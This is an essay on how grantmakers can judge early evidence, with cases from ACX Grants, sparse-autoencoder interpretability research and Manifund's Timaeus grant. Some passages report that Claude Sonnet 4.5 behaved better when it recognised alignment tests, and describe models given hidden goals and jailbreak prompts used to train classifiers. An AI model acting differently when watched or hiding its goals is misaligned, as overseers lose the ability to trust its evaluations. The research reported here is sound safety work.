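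*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed a new evaluation of the fund among Giving What We Can's next priorities. But the fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its head, Caleb Parikh (2026), explained that its managers were leaving for other work and that its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. He therefore thought a new team should not inherit the name. If he is right, much of what the fund learned from its grants was never written down in a form another funder could use, although Parikh is advising the team that has taken over its role.

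That team runs the Transformative AI Fund, which started with a grant of about $1 million, mostly or entirely from the old fund's remaining money. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. He has promised quarterly public reports that include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026.

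Giving What We Can has decided that its 2023 verdict does not apply to the new fund, and *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) schedules a fresh evaluation for early 2027. If the new fund's grants average roughly $43,000, as the old one's did, its starting money will pay for about 23 of them. The evaluators may have about as many grants to examine as Sempere did, but none will be more than a few months old.

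## ACX Grants: what repeated follow-up taught, and how it could mislead

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers published few assessments of their own results. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has twice asked his first grantees for updates and published most of what they told him. His programme, ACX Grants, supports projects in many fields, including drug development, voting reform, animal welfare and AI safety. He announced the first two rounds in late 2021 and early 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (June 2025) puts their total cost at about $3 million.

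Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* describes how Alexander, a beginner at grantmaking, sorted through 656 applications, often on subjects he knew little about. He passed the AI applications to the Long-Term Future Fund and recruited reviewers for the rest. Five biology reviewers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, while his own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. He took this as a sign that the reviewers were picking up something real, though reviewers with the same tastes would also agree. His updates don't compare the reviewers' ratings with the later results, which could have tested this.

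### One year and three years later

In the one-year updates, published on Astral Codex Ten in late 2022, grantees rated their own progress at an average of 6.5 out of 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. Alexander thought they might have been too pessimistic when they applied, be exaggerating now, or really have done better than expected. He wasn't sure he had learned anything, because most projects had nothing decisive to report.

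| Project | Grant | Self-rating in 2022 | What was known in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software to check the designs of drug trials | $100,000 | 10 | The team built it and showed it to regulators, then left for AI safety research |
| Manifold, a site where anyone can create a prediction market | $20,000 | 9 | More than 150,000 markets and several spin-off projects |
| Open-source vaccines | $100,000 | 6 | No reply, and nothing on the group's website from after 2022 |
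| Tutoring software | $40,000 | 5 | AI overtook the idea, but the work led to a start-up that helps programmers learn unfamiliar code |
| Research on how the brain represents precision | $40,000 | 1 | Harder than expected, so the researcher returned the money |

The ratings for Manifold and the brain research held up well. The other ratings were less useful because they measured progress on a plan, and the plans changed. The drug-trial team made its method about ten million times more efficient, but after the release of GPT-4 it expected powerful AI sooner and changed fields. A funder who expanded the project because of its 10 out of 10 rating would have been paying for work that was about to stop.

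Alexander marked 13 of the 40 first-round entries "no update" or "no response" in 2025. Eleven of those 13 grantees had rated themselves in 2022, averaging 6.1, compared with 7.0 for the other 22 who gave ratings. The silent group may contain more than its share of weak projects, but the difference is small. Many people told Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folders. One silent grantee, the Good Science Project, which campaigns for better federal science funding, is among those that impressed him most. Another had been modelling food supplies after global disasters. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten explained that the researcher had changed jobs and that the work had produced a peer-reviewed paper.

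### A result nobody could classify

One first-round grant gave $10,000 to a campaign for approval voting in Seattle's primary elections. Under approval voting, people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. The proposal qualified for the November 2022 ballot, but the city council added a rival proposal for instant-runoff voting, in which people rank the candidates. Three councillors said they hoped neither would pass. The council's proposal narrowly won, and Seattle will use instant-runoff voting from 2027.

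The campaign didn't achieve its aim, but the council might never have offered a reform without it. If so, whether the campaign deserves credit or blame depends on whether instant-runoff voting improves a primary that sends two candidates to the general election. The grantee found this hard to guess and wasn't sure what to measure. One suggestion was to see how close the November 2027 general elections are, since a close race might mean the primary had chosen two competitive candidates. But a few races can't show whether it did, because margins vary for many other reasons.

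Alexander asked whether this counted as a success and didn't answer, but later in the same post he listed Seattle's new voting system among his grantees' accomplishments. Someone counting successes from that list would include the grant, but anyone who checked it against the original announcement would call it a failure, and neither person would know whether to fund another voting campaign.

### Putting a value on the whole programme

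Alexander also roughly estimated what the grants were worth. He valued the resulting companies at about $50 million and assumed that an early investor would own 5%, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be companies. If the charitable four-fifths had done equally well, they would be worth another $10 million, for a total of $12.5 million on $3 million spent.

He could find only three companies worth more than $1 million: Manifold, Highway Pharmaceuticals and Valuebase, which estimates land values. Valuebase had raised $14 million, and Highway's founder commented on Astral Codex Ten that Valuebase was probably worth three to five times that amount, or $42 million to $70 million. If Manifold is worth its last known value of $22 million and Highway is worth $5 million, Valuebase accounts for 61% to 72% of the three companies' combined value. Without Valuebase, the same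 method values the whole programme at about $6.8 million. Such dependence is normal when returns are heavy-tailed, but it means one company's valuation can determine how more than 70 grants are judged.

The step from companies to charities is even weaker. Unlike Valuebase, a campaign for better voting has no investors to set a price on it, so the calculation has to assume the charities' value, which is what a funder would want to find out. Alexander called the calculation a sanity check and expected errors in both directions.

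### Lobbying groups and visible progress

The lobbying and advocacy groups impressed Alexander most. Good Ancestors, an Australian group that grew out of a first-round grant, had persuaded its government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, among other things. He thought its work justified a substantial part of the cost of all his grants. Another group had a bill before the US Congress to give tax credits to people who donate a kidney to a stranger.

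He also cautioned that lobbyists may be better than scientists at sounding successful, and that politicians are good at making people feel heard without changing anything. Some other grantmakers had told him that a lobbying group they funded looked excellent but might be doing harm by drawing attention away from better ones.

Funders can mistake *legible* success, which outsiders can easily see, for real success. A lobbying group can point to meetings and sponsors, but ineffective groups can often get those too, so the signal may have a high false-positive rate. By October 2025, 29 members of Congress had cosponsored the kidney bill, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), and newspapers had covered it. Yet prediction markets gave it only a 25% chance of passing that year. In June, Alexander had quoted 45%, though that figure may have had a later deadline, and he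 warned that few people were trading in those markets.

The same error can make good science look worse than it is. Alexander was most ambivalent about his science grants because he could see the papers they produced but couldn't tell whether those papers had changed anything. One group surveyed public attitudes to trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and published its results as planned. He liked the paper but found its effects hard to measure.

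### Doubts that seemed to prove right

Alexander sometimes thought a project was a cool idea but couldn't see how it would pay off. He wrote in 2025 that this doubt was correct in almost every case and that he should have taken it more seriously. He acknowledged that some of these projects might have done good in ways that are hard to measure.

The reasons he gave in 2021, in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, make the lesson look less certain. He wrote then that he had no idea how Manifold's plan would play out, and no idea what to do with the Australian political operative whose year of work led to Good Ancestors. These are now two of his favourite grants. Those doubts may not be quite the kind he had in mind in 2025, but doubts are easier to remember when a project later disappoints.

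The open-source vaccine group is a clearer case. In 2025 Alexander wrote that he should have been able to predict that it wouldn't overcome the regulatory and practical obstacles. He had already predicted in 2021 that it probably wouldn't get regulatory approval, but he funded it anyway for several reasons, including to be ready for a pandemic much worse than COVID. No such pandemic came, so that reason was never tested. The group's apparent decline still counts against that reason, since a group that has faded away can't help in the next emergency.

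Psychologists call the general error *outcome bias*: judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker could have known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five studies in which students read about medical decisions or gambles and their results. The students rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first study with 692 people instead of the original 20 and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

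A funder should still take outcomes into account, because it doesn't know the true odds of success. But one failure is usually weak evidence about those odds. Suppose a funder thinks a type of grant is equally likely to have a 20% success rate, which would make it a good bet, or a 5% rate, which would not. One failure should lower the probability that it is a good bet only from 50% to 46%, while one success should raise it to 80%.

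People can also overcorrect by treating every ambitious failure as a good bet that was unlucky. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised AI safety researchers whose ambitious work had not succeeded. Another researcher replied that he wished Braun had praised only those whose work had looked worthwhile beforehand.

### Credentials and the missing applicants

To Alexander's disappointment, people with impressive credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. His example was Innovate Animal Ag, which promotes technology for determining a chick's sex before it hatches, so that egg producers don't have to kill male chicks. Its founder had been to Yale and worked at Google, and Open Philanthropy already supported the organization. In his 2022 retrospective, Alexander had warned that a funder who backs only prestigious people could be replaced by a simple rule to do the same.

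He had reservations about this lesson too. Manifold was a small start-up and one of his biggest successes. A prestigious group might also have found the money elsewhere, in which case his grant achieved less. Innovate Animal Ag, though, seemed to need the grant.

A reader objected that Alexander had partly selected for credentials and was probably better at judging people who had them. Suppose 20% of applicants are good, with or without credentials, but the funder's reviews have rates of 80/10 for credentialed applicants and 60/30 for the rest. Of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the funder makes these choices:

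| | Good applicants funded | Other applicants funded | Share of grantees who are good | Good applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With credentials | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |
| Without credentials | 120 | 240 | 33% | 80 |

Credentialed grantees do twice as well, although the two groups of applicants are equally good. A funder that can't improve its reviews should still favour credentialed applicants. But if it concludes that people without credentials are less able, it will miss the better option of learning to judge them, and it will never find out about the 80 good applicants it turned away.

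The follow-ups, like the NIH studies, contain no data on rejected applicants. Another reader suggested asking rejected applicants whether their projects had progressed anyway. The first round would be a good place to start, because about 500 applicants had agreed to let Alexander post their proposals publicly. He had also rejected some people only because he couldn't find anyone qualified to assess them. Their later results would be especially useful, since no reviewer had judged their proposals poor.

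### Fast, clear communicators and the hot stove effect

Alexander found that the best grantees often worked very quickly. Manifold's team once built something he had asked about and was pressing him to launch a trial version before some other teams had answered his message. He also found that people who wrote well were more likely to succeed than those who were hard to understand. He called the lesson about writing self-serving, since he is a writer, and admitted that he sometimes takes a week or two to answer email himself. A reader added that quick replies would mean less once applicants knew that a funder was looking for them.

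Part of the pattern may come from the timing of the follow-up, as with the early citation counts of novel papers. Three years is enough time for a website to succeed, but rarely enough for a drug. The first round included a $150,000 grant for oxfendazole, a possible treatment for parasitic worms that was still in mid-stage trials in 2025.

If these lessons are wrong, a funder that acts on them may never find out, because avoiding whatever has gone badly yields no new evidence about it. Denrell and March (2001) called this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either.

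Suppose slow, unclear applicants succeed 30% of the time, and 100 funders each make five grants to them. About 17 of the funders will see no successes. If they stop, they will go on believing that such applicants never succeed. The other 83 will see an average success rate of 36%, but as they keep making grants, their estimates will drift down towards 30%. Further grants correct only the overestimates, so the average belief across all 100 funders settles at about 25%.

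A funder can have this problem even without completely abandoning a type of grant. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias remains if people merely choose the disappointing option less often. The bias also affects most people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, so careful reasoning about the available evidence isn't enough to remove it.

### What the remedies would cost

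Each remedy addresses a different error. The costs below are rough estimates for a programme of this size.

| Error | Remedy | Cost | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaking visible progress for success | Name the final result that matters before paying, and later ask an independent expert whether it happened | A few minutes per grant at first, then perhaps a day of expert time | The result may take many years or stay invisible |
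| Judging a decision by its outcome | Record reasons and odds, and ask new reviewers to judge the original application without knowing the outcome | A few minutes per grant, plus a second review | Reviewers may already know about famous successes |
| Ignoring rejected applicants | Contact a sample of 100 | About 100 hours | Some will have failed only for lack of money |
| Hot stove effect | Make five more grants of a type that disappointed | Over $200,000 at the first round's average grant size | Many abandoned types really are poor |

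Recording reasons takes little effort, but it only partly solves the second problem. It stops a funder from misremembering what it expected (*hindsight bias*). But *Looking back on the London Olympics*, by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, found that hindsight and outcome bias affect people's judgments independently. A funder with a perfect record of its reasons could therefore still judge them too harshly after a failure. Looking at the record before discussing the result helps, as *Trust the process not the product* (Colorado Division of Probation Services, 2019) recommends for reviews of probation cases.

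Hiding the result from reviewers is a more direct remedy. Alexander considered it for some projects from the previous year that private investors had funded in the hope that he would pay them back if the work succeeded. He had promised to judge these projects by the same standards as new applications, but they would have a track record by then. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, he wondered whether to present them to reviewers as new charities, but had trouble seeing how this "complicated web of lies" would work. The alternative was to ask experts what they thought the results were worth.

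Retrying abandoned types of grant is by far the most expensive remedy for the hot stove effect, and a funder shouldn't try to eliminate the effect entirely. Five average grants would use about an eighth of the $1.6 million that Alexander publicly listed for 2025. That could be worthwhile for a broad category such as applicants without credentials, where a mistake would affect every later round, but not for a narrow one that the funder would rarely support anyway.

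### What changed in the 2025 round

Alexander didn't think the results clearly justified continuing, but he leaned towards it and opened a third round that summer. In the clearest change, Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant 2025* (2025) introduced agreements that would give the programme a claim to shares if a grantee became a successful company. Some earlier grantees had become valuable, and he wanted to reinvest such gains in later rounds. The agreements may help the programme last longer, but they don't correct the four errors. They could even make it more tempting to fund projects whose success would be easy to see, though he said he would still choose projects for their charitable value.

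He received 654 applications and funded 42. Good Ancestors got another $65,000 and the kidney campaign another $94,000, so two of the groups that had impressed him most will be tested further. He also kept funding the kind of science projects he had been ambivalent about, including research on antibiotic resistance and on yeast that could make cheaper drugs. This gives some protection against the hot stove effect, whether or not he intended it.

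He again published short reasons for most of the grants, but generally not their odds of success. A later reviewer can compare those reasons with how the projects turn out. He announced no plan to track rejected applicants, and told new grantees only that he might ask for an update every few years. When he published the results in October 2025, he still hadn't judged the investor-funded projects. He expected the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027, when most of the 2025 grants will be little more than a year old.

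## Sparse autoencoders: early measures that did not predict usefulness

A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for breaking down the internal activity of an AI model into parts that people can understand. Unlike Alexander, researchers working on these tools could measure their progress within a day or so of starting an experiment. From late 2023, they published a series of new designs that scored better on the standard measures. Later tests found that doing well on those measures was weak evidence that the tool was useful.

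AI companies paid for much of this research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all trained sparse autoencoders on their own models. This case is therefore about judging a research direction rather than a single grant, but a foundation considering funding the area would have had the same measures available.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called *activations*, which it updates at each layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 of them at each layer. A single number is hard to interpret because it helps represent many unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, the model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list. This works as long as only a few concepts are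 active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this packing. Its encoder converts the activations x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed direction d for each entry that isn't zero (plus a constant, left out here):

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The entries of z are called *latents*. In the standard version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

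‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations, the second penalises latents for being active, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept, such as legal terminology. But training is sensitive to its settings, and latents can duplicate or absorb one another, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

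Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against, so researchers used proxies. One was reconstruction error, often reported as the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains. Another was sparsity, measured as the average number of latents active at a time. Since allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier, researchers compared designs by their error at a given level of sparsity. They also scored how interpretable the latents looked. A language model read passages that activated a latent and described what they had in common, and a model then used the description to predict which other passages would activate it.

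### Tests against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tried using them to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful, a task people already wanted done. *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compares them with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples.

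The team trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse). It then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. The team expected the autoencoders to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training data.

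The linear probe did better on unfamiliar prompts than the classifiers built on autoencoder latents. It ranked a harmful unfamiliar prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.999, where guessing gets 0.5). Classifiers that used a single latent could not fit even the training data. Those that used about 20 latents did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

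The team also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. With the team's standard autoencoders, this lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, because the autoencoders had discarded information that mattered mainly for the unfamiliar prompts.

In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. They had already helped it find a flaw in its own data, where only the harmless examples contained questions. (Fixing such flaws helped the linear probes too, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed.)

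Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. They did the work in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and presented it at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested ordinary conditions and four difficult ones: very little training data, far more examples of one class than the other, wrong labels, and test text that differed from the training text.

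Most of these comparisons simulated a person who has several methods, picks the one that does best on one set of data, and then uses it on another. Adding autoencoders to five ordinary methods brought no consistent benefit. In ordinary conditions, this person would choose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would be slightly lower than with the five ordinary methods alone.

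Autoencoders beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of datasets when both used just the last token of the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoders use the whole prompt but kept the ordinary methods on the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods could use the whole prompt too. A funder who saw only the 19.6% figure would have thought the method far more promising than it was.

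One latent, for example, identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better in ordinary conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than a year of work on better designs produced little or no gain on these tasks.

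### Random models and known features

An interpretability score should at least be lower for an untrained model than for a trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones on both interpretability and reconstruction. When the researchers fed in fresh random noise for every token, interpretability fell to about chance. So the score does respond to patterns, but these can be patterns in the text that a random network preserves.

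The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smaller models. Latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became more abstract in later layers. Someone who looked at the latents might notice this difference, but the average score does not show it. The score has a high false-positive rate as a signal that an autoencoder has found what a model learned.

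Korznikov and colleagues had no true list of features to check against, so they made one. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, some common and some very rare, with about 20 active at a time. A summary of the February 2026 version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the autoencoders explained 71% of the variation in these activations but recovered only about 9% of the features. The current version gives separate results for four designs, all of which explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered between 7% and 9% of the features, while the fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%. Reconstruction scores therefore did not distinguish TopK from designs that recovered far fewer features.

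The autoencoders found the most common features and missed the rest. In this experiment, the most common 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all activity, so an autoencoder could reconstruct most of the activations while missing most of the features. This would be a serious weakness in safety research if the concepts that matter most, such as an intention to deceive, are rarely active. It may be fixable, since in a simpler version where all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them while the other designs recovered almost none.

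Korznikov and colleagues then returned to real language models and compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had one part restricted to random or nearly random values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in a model without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

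"Partly random" is a little misleading. One of the strongest of these versions kept each direction at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, where 1 means identical. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature, so training can bring a direction to a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature and still meet this condition. Still, training each autoencoder took only about 12 hours on a single processor, so a funder could reasonably ask for a similar comparison before trusting a high score.

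Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures in the field's standard test suite and advised researchers to stop using two of them. At some settings, scores on both got worse the longer an autoencoder trained. One of the two also ranked a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin had built from the known features of an artificial model, below 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable measure used the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, but it still separated similar designs poorly. For several other measures, the top-ranked design changed with the random seed. Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure of all, but a steady measure can still be of little use for making decisions.

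### How much one failed application should count

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that DeepMind's test did not address the main claims for sparse autoencoders. He argued that even if researchers could split a model's activity perfectly into understandable concepts, a classifier built from a few of those concepts might not handle unfamiliar prompts any better. He thought the result showed more about the limits of interpretability in general than about sparse autoencoders, on a task where there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, and said they were now much less sure that even the best possible autoencoder should have won.

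Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that he had changed his mind for several reasons, not just because of one test. He said that several other attempts had failed, researchers kept finding new flaws in autoencoders, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved only discovery. He would also have been happy if autoencoders had come a close second, but the gap was large.

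The number of failures matters, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose a method that will prove valuable for safety wins a comparison like this 30% of the time, and one that won't wins 10% of the time. A funder who initially gives the method a 30% chance of being valuable should lower that to 25% after one loss. That is still above the 16.7% funding threshold from the earlier example, so the funder should continue funding it. After four independent losses the probability is 14%, and the funder should stop. DeepMind cited four losses: its own, the one from Kantamneni and colleagues, and two by other groups on removing dangerous knowledge from models and steering their behaviour.

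These negative results were not fully independent, though. Nanda and Rajamanoharan helped write both classifier studies, which mainly used DeepMind's autoencoders at the same layer of closely related models. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* thought that using one layer for every task was unfair to autoencoders, because a concept may be easier to isolate at another layer. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a model from Meta with another group's autoencoders, which makes a fault specific to DeepMind's autoencoders less likely.

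Sparse autoencoders can also be used when researchers don't know what to look for, whereas linear probes need labelled examples. Most of the later results in favour of sparse autoencoders come from this kind of work. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how OpenAI uses them to investigate why a model has started to misbehave after further training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses them to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

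The most direct evidence is in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (September 2026), which tests detectors that are given only examples of safe text and must flag anything unusual. Running one existing detector on latents instead of raw activations raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. That is a large gain, but the paper does not claim that latents are a good representation in general.

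When labels exist, the newer evidence still favours simple methods. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an image-recognition test in which a simple classifier with labels scored 0.998 out of 1 and the best combination of latents scored 0.897, though the classifier had more help from the labels. The 2025 tests therefore gave funders good reason to stop paying for ever lower reconstruction error, but not to abandon autoencoders altogether.

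### When a proxy shortens the wait

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out mathematically when an early observation makes up for a late outcome. They studied a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which a decision maker chooses T times among K options and learns about each only by trying it. After each choice, she immediately sees one of S possible early readings. The actual loss, a number between 0 and 1, arrives d rounds later. Her *regret* is her total loss minus what it would have been had she always chosen the single best option.

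If each reading always has the same average loss, the lowest regret she can guarantee grows as

√((K + min(S, d))T)

where min(S, d) is the smaller of S and d. If the loss that goes with a reading can shift arbitrarily over time, it grows as

√((K + d)T)

which is the same as if she had no early readings at all. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so they are better for comparing situations than for predicting a total.

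Suppose a funder chooses among 10 research directions 1,000 times, gets a reading of "poor", "fair" or "good" after each choice, and sees the outcome 50 rounds later. The formulas give about 114 if the link between reading and outcome is stable and 245 if it can shift. The table shows some variations.

| Possible readings (S) | Delay in rounds (d) | Stable link | Shifting link, or no proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
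| 3 | 50 | 114 | 245 |
| 3 | 200 | 114 | 458 |
| 3 | 2 | 110 | 110 |
| 60 | 50 | 245 | 245 |

If a proxy has only three possible values and a stable link to outcomes, quadrupling the delay does not change the rate. But a proxy does not help if outcomes arrive almost at once, or if it has so many possible values that learning what each one means takes longer than waiting for the outcomes.

The method that achieves the lower rate waits for real outcomes until it has about d of them for a given reading of the proxy. After that, it uses a cautious estimate of the average past loss instead of waiting whenever that reading appears. With three readings and a delay of 50, it has to wait in at most about 300 of the 1,000 rounds.

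The model allows an option, such as a research direction, to produce good readings one year and poor ones the next, provided that a good reading still means the same thing. A reading must also mean the same thing whichever option produced it, because the loss in this model depends only on the reading. Reconstruction failed this second condition in the experiment with known features, where four designs had nearly the same reading but one had recovered about five times as many features.

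The worst case is when the link between a proxy and outcomes changes arbitrarily. If the link changes slowly, the proxy may still be useful, as long as the funder keeps checking it against recent outcomes.

### Why alignment funders can't yet check the link

A funder that makes ten grants a year and waits five years for each outcome faces a delay of 50 rounds. To learn what three readings mean, it would need about 50 completed outcomes for each, or 150 in all. Even if the three readings came up equally often, that would take 20 years, with 15 to make the grants and five more for the last outcomes to arrive. The 1,000 decisions in the example would take a century. Nobody yet has any completed outcomes for methods meant to control AI systems far more capable than today's.

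What a measure indicates can also change when a new model comes out. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes Anthropic's usual alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the part of its activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The suppression might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour, though DeepMind doubts it. If DeepMind is right, the perfect score was weaker evidence of alignment than it would have been for a model that couldn't recognise the tests.

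Researchers learned this by examining the new model. A funder deciding in 2023 what to support would have had to guess what results the tests would give on models that did not yet exist.

### DeepMind's turn to safety tasks

By December 2025 the DeepMind team thought it would have made much faster progress on sparse autoencoders if it had judged them by what they could do. It felt it had learned little either way in the first six months after Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on them. It now advises researchers to start from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. It also advises them to pick a *proxy task*, something they can try on today's models to track progress towards the goal, and to attempt it with the simplest methods first.

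The team considers a proxy task good enough if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. Aid researchers use a similar test before collecting data.

The change is an improvement because interpretability scores could be high even for a random model. Beating a linear probe at detecting harmful requests is a much harder test, and it produces quick results that can change what a team does next, as they did at DeepMind.

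But a proxy task shows only whether a method is useful on today's models. Whether that usefulness will carry over to later models is as uncertain as before, and Google DeepMind accepts that researchers can rarely study their real goal directly. It also warns that people who try too hard to do well on a proxy task will exploit its quirks. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly plan to lie could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, describes this as the main risk of the approach.

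Researchers can reduce that risk by removing shortcuts as they find them. In one proxy task, they give a model a hidden goal and ask others to discover it. DeepMind praised the original version but pointed out that participants could search the model's training documents, some of which were obviously suspicious. In 2026 Anthropic researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that AI agents could find the cause of such a model's misbehaviour without seeing those documents. The agents used natural language autoencoders, a newer tool that describes a model's activity in words, and did better than agents without it. People had deliberately made this model misaligned, and the approach remains untested on a model that became misaligned by itself.

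Some researchers object that the approach favours quick wins. For open-ended projects, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task where the findings make a difference. A commenter replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before inventing them. The team concedes that the biggest breakthroughs may come from undirected research, and its own members disagree about how much of it there should be. But the team thinks researchers already do too much undirected research because they enjoy it.

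Two weeks may be long enough for a laboratory team that can run an experiment overnight and return to an idea later. It would be far too short for most grants, because the Hughes investigators needed four or five years to pull ahead, and dropping a direction after one bad result risks the hot stove effect. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers who ran the 113-dataset study, also considers it reasonable to keep working on more ambitious kinds of autoencoder, since many great advances took years to produce results.

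A funder can allow that much time and still ask for an early comparison with a simple method. DeepMind published its test about 17 months after the first wave of papers, but the test needed only a few thousand prompts and a classifier that takes very little compute. Researchers could have run some version of it as soon as they had an autoencoder for a chat model.

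## Early grants to Timaeus: later funding as a measure of success

A funder that can't test a method as DeepMind did may instead look at whether larger funders later support the same people. The charity Manifund did this in 2026. Timaeus, a small research group it had funded early on, had just merged into Resolution, a new organisation with $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argued that its early grants to Timaeus had been worth more than all the money its grant programme had ever given away.

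### One expert, one budget

Manifund launched its regranting programme in 2023 with 14 regrantors and $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. Each regrantor had a budget of $50,000 to $400,000 and could decide alone how to spend it. Manifund checked that the grants were legitimate and published the reasons for them. It hoped that people who knew the field would spot good projects before the large funders did, and it expected most grants to take less than two weeks.

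That summer Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues asked for money to study *developmental interpretability*, or how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They suspected that much of this structure forms in *phase transitions*, which are fairly sudden reorganisations, and that a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory could help detect them. According to Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, the hope is to predict when dangerous capabilities will emerge and intervene early. The team proposed to Manifund that they spend six months finding out whether the agenda was viable, so the grant was exploratory. They expected to find that it was viable, and expected new alignment techniques within two years.

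Four regrantors gave $143,200 between them. Most of it came from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had mentored Hoogland in the MATS training programme.

Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), reviewed six of the programme's grants for Manifund, three he liked and three he thought were a poor fit.

| Grant | Sum | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 | First funding for a new idea, which let the team start months earlier |
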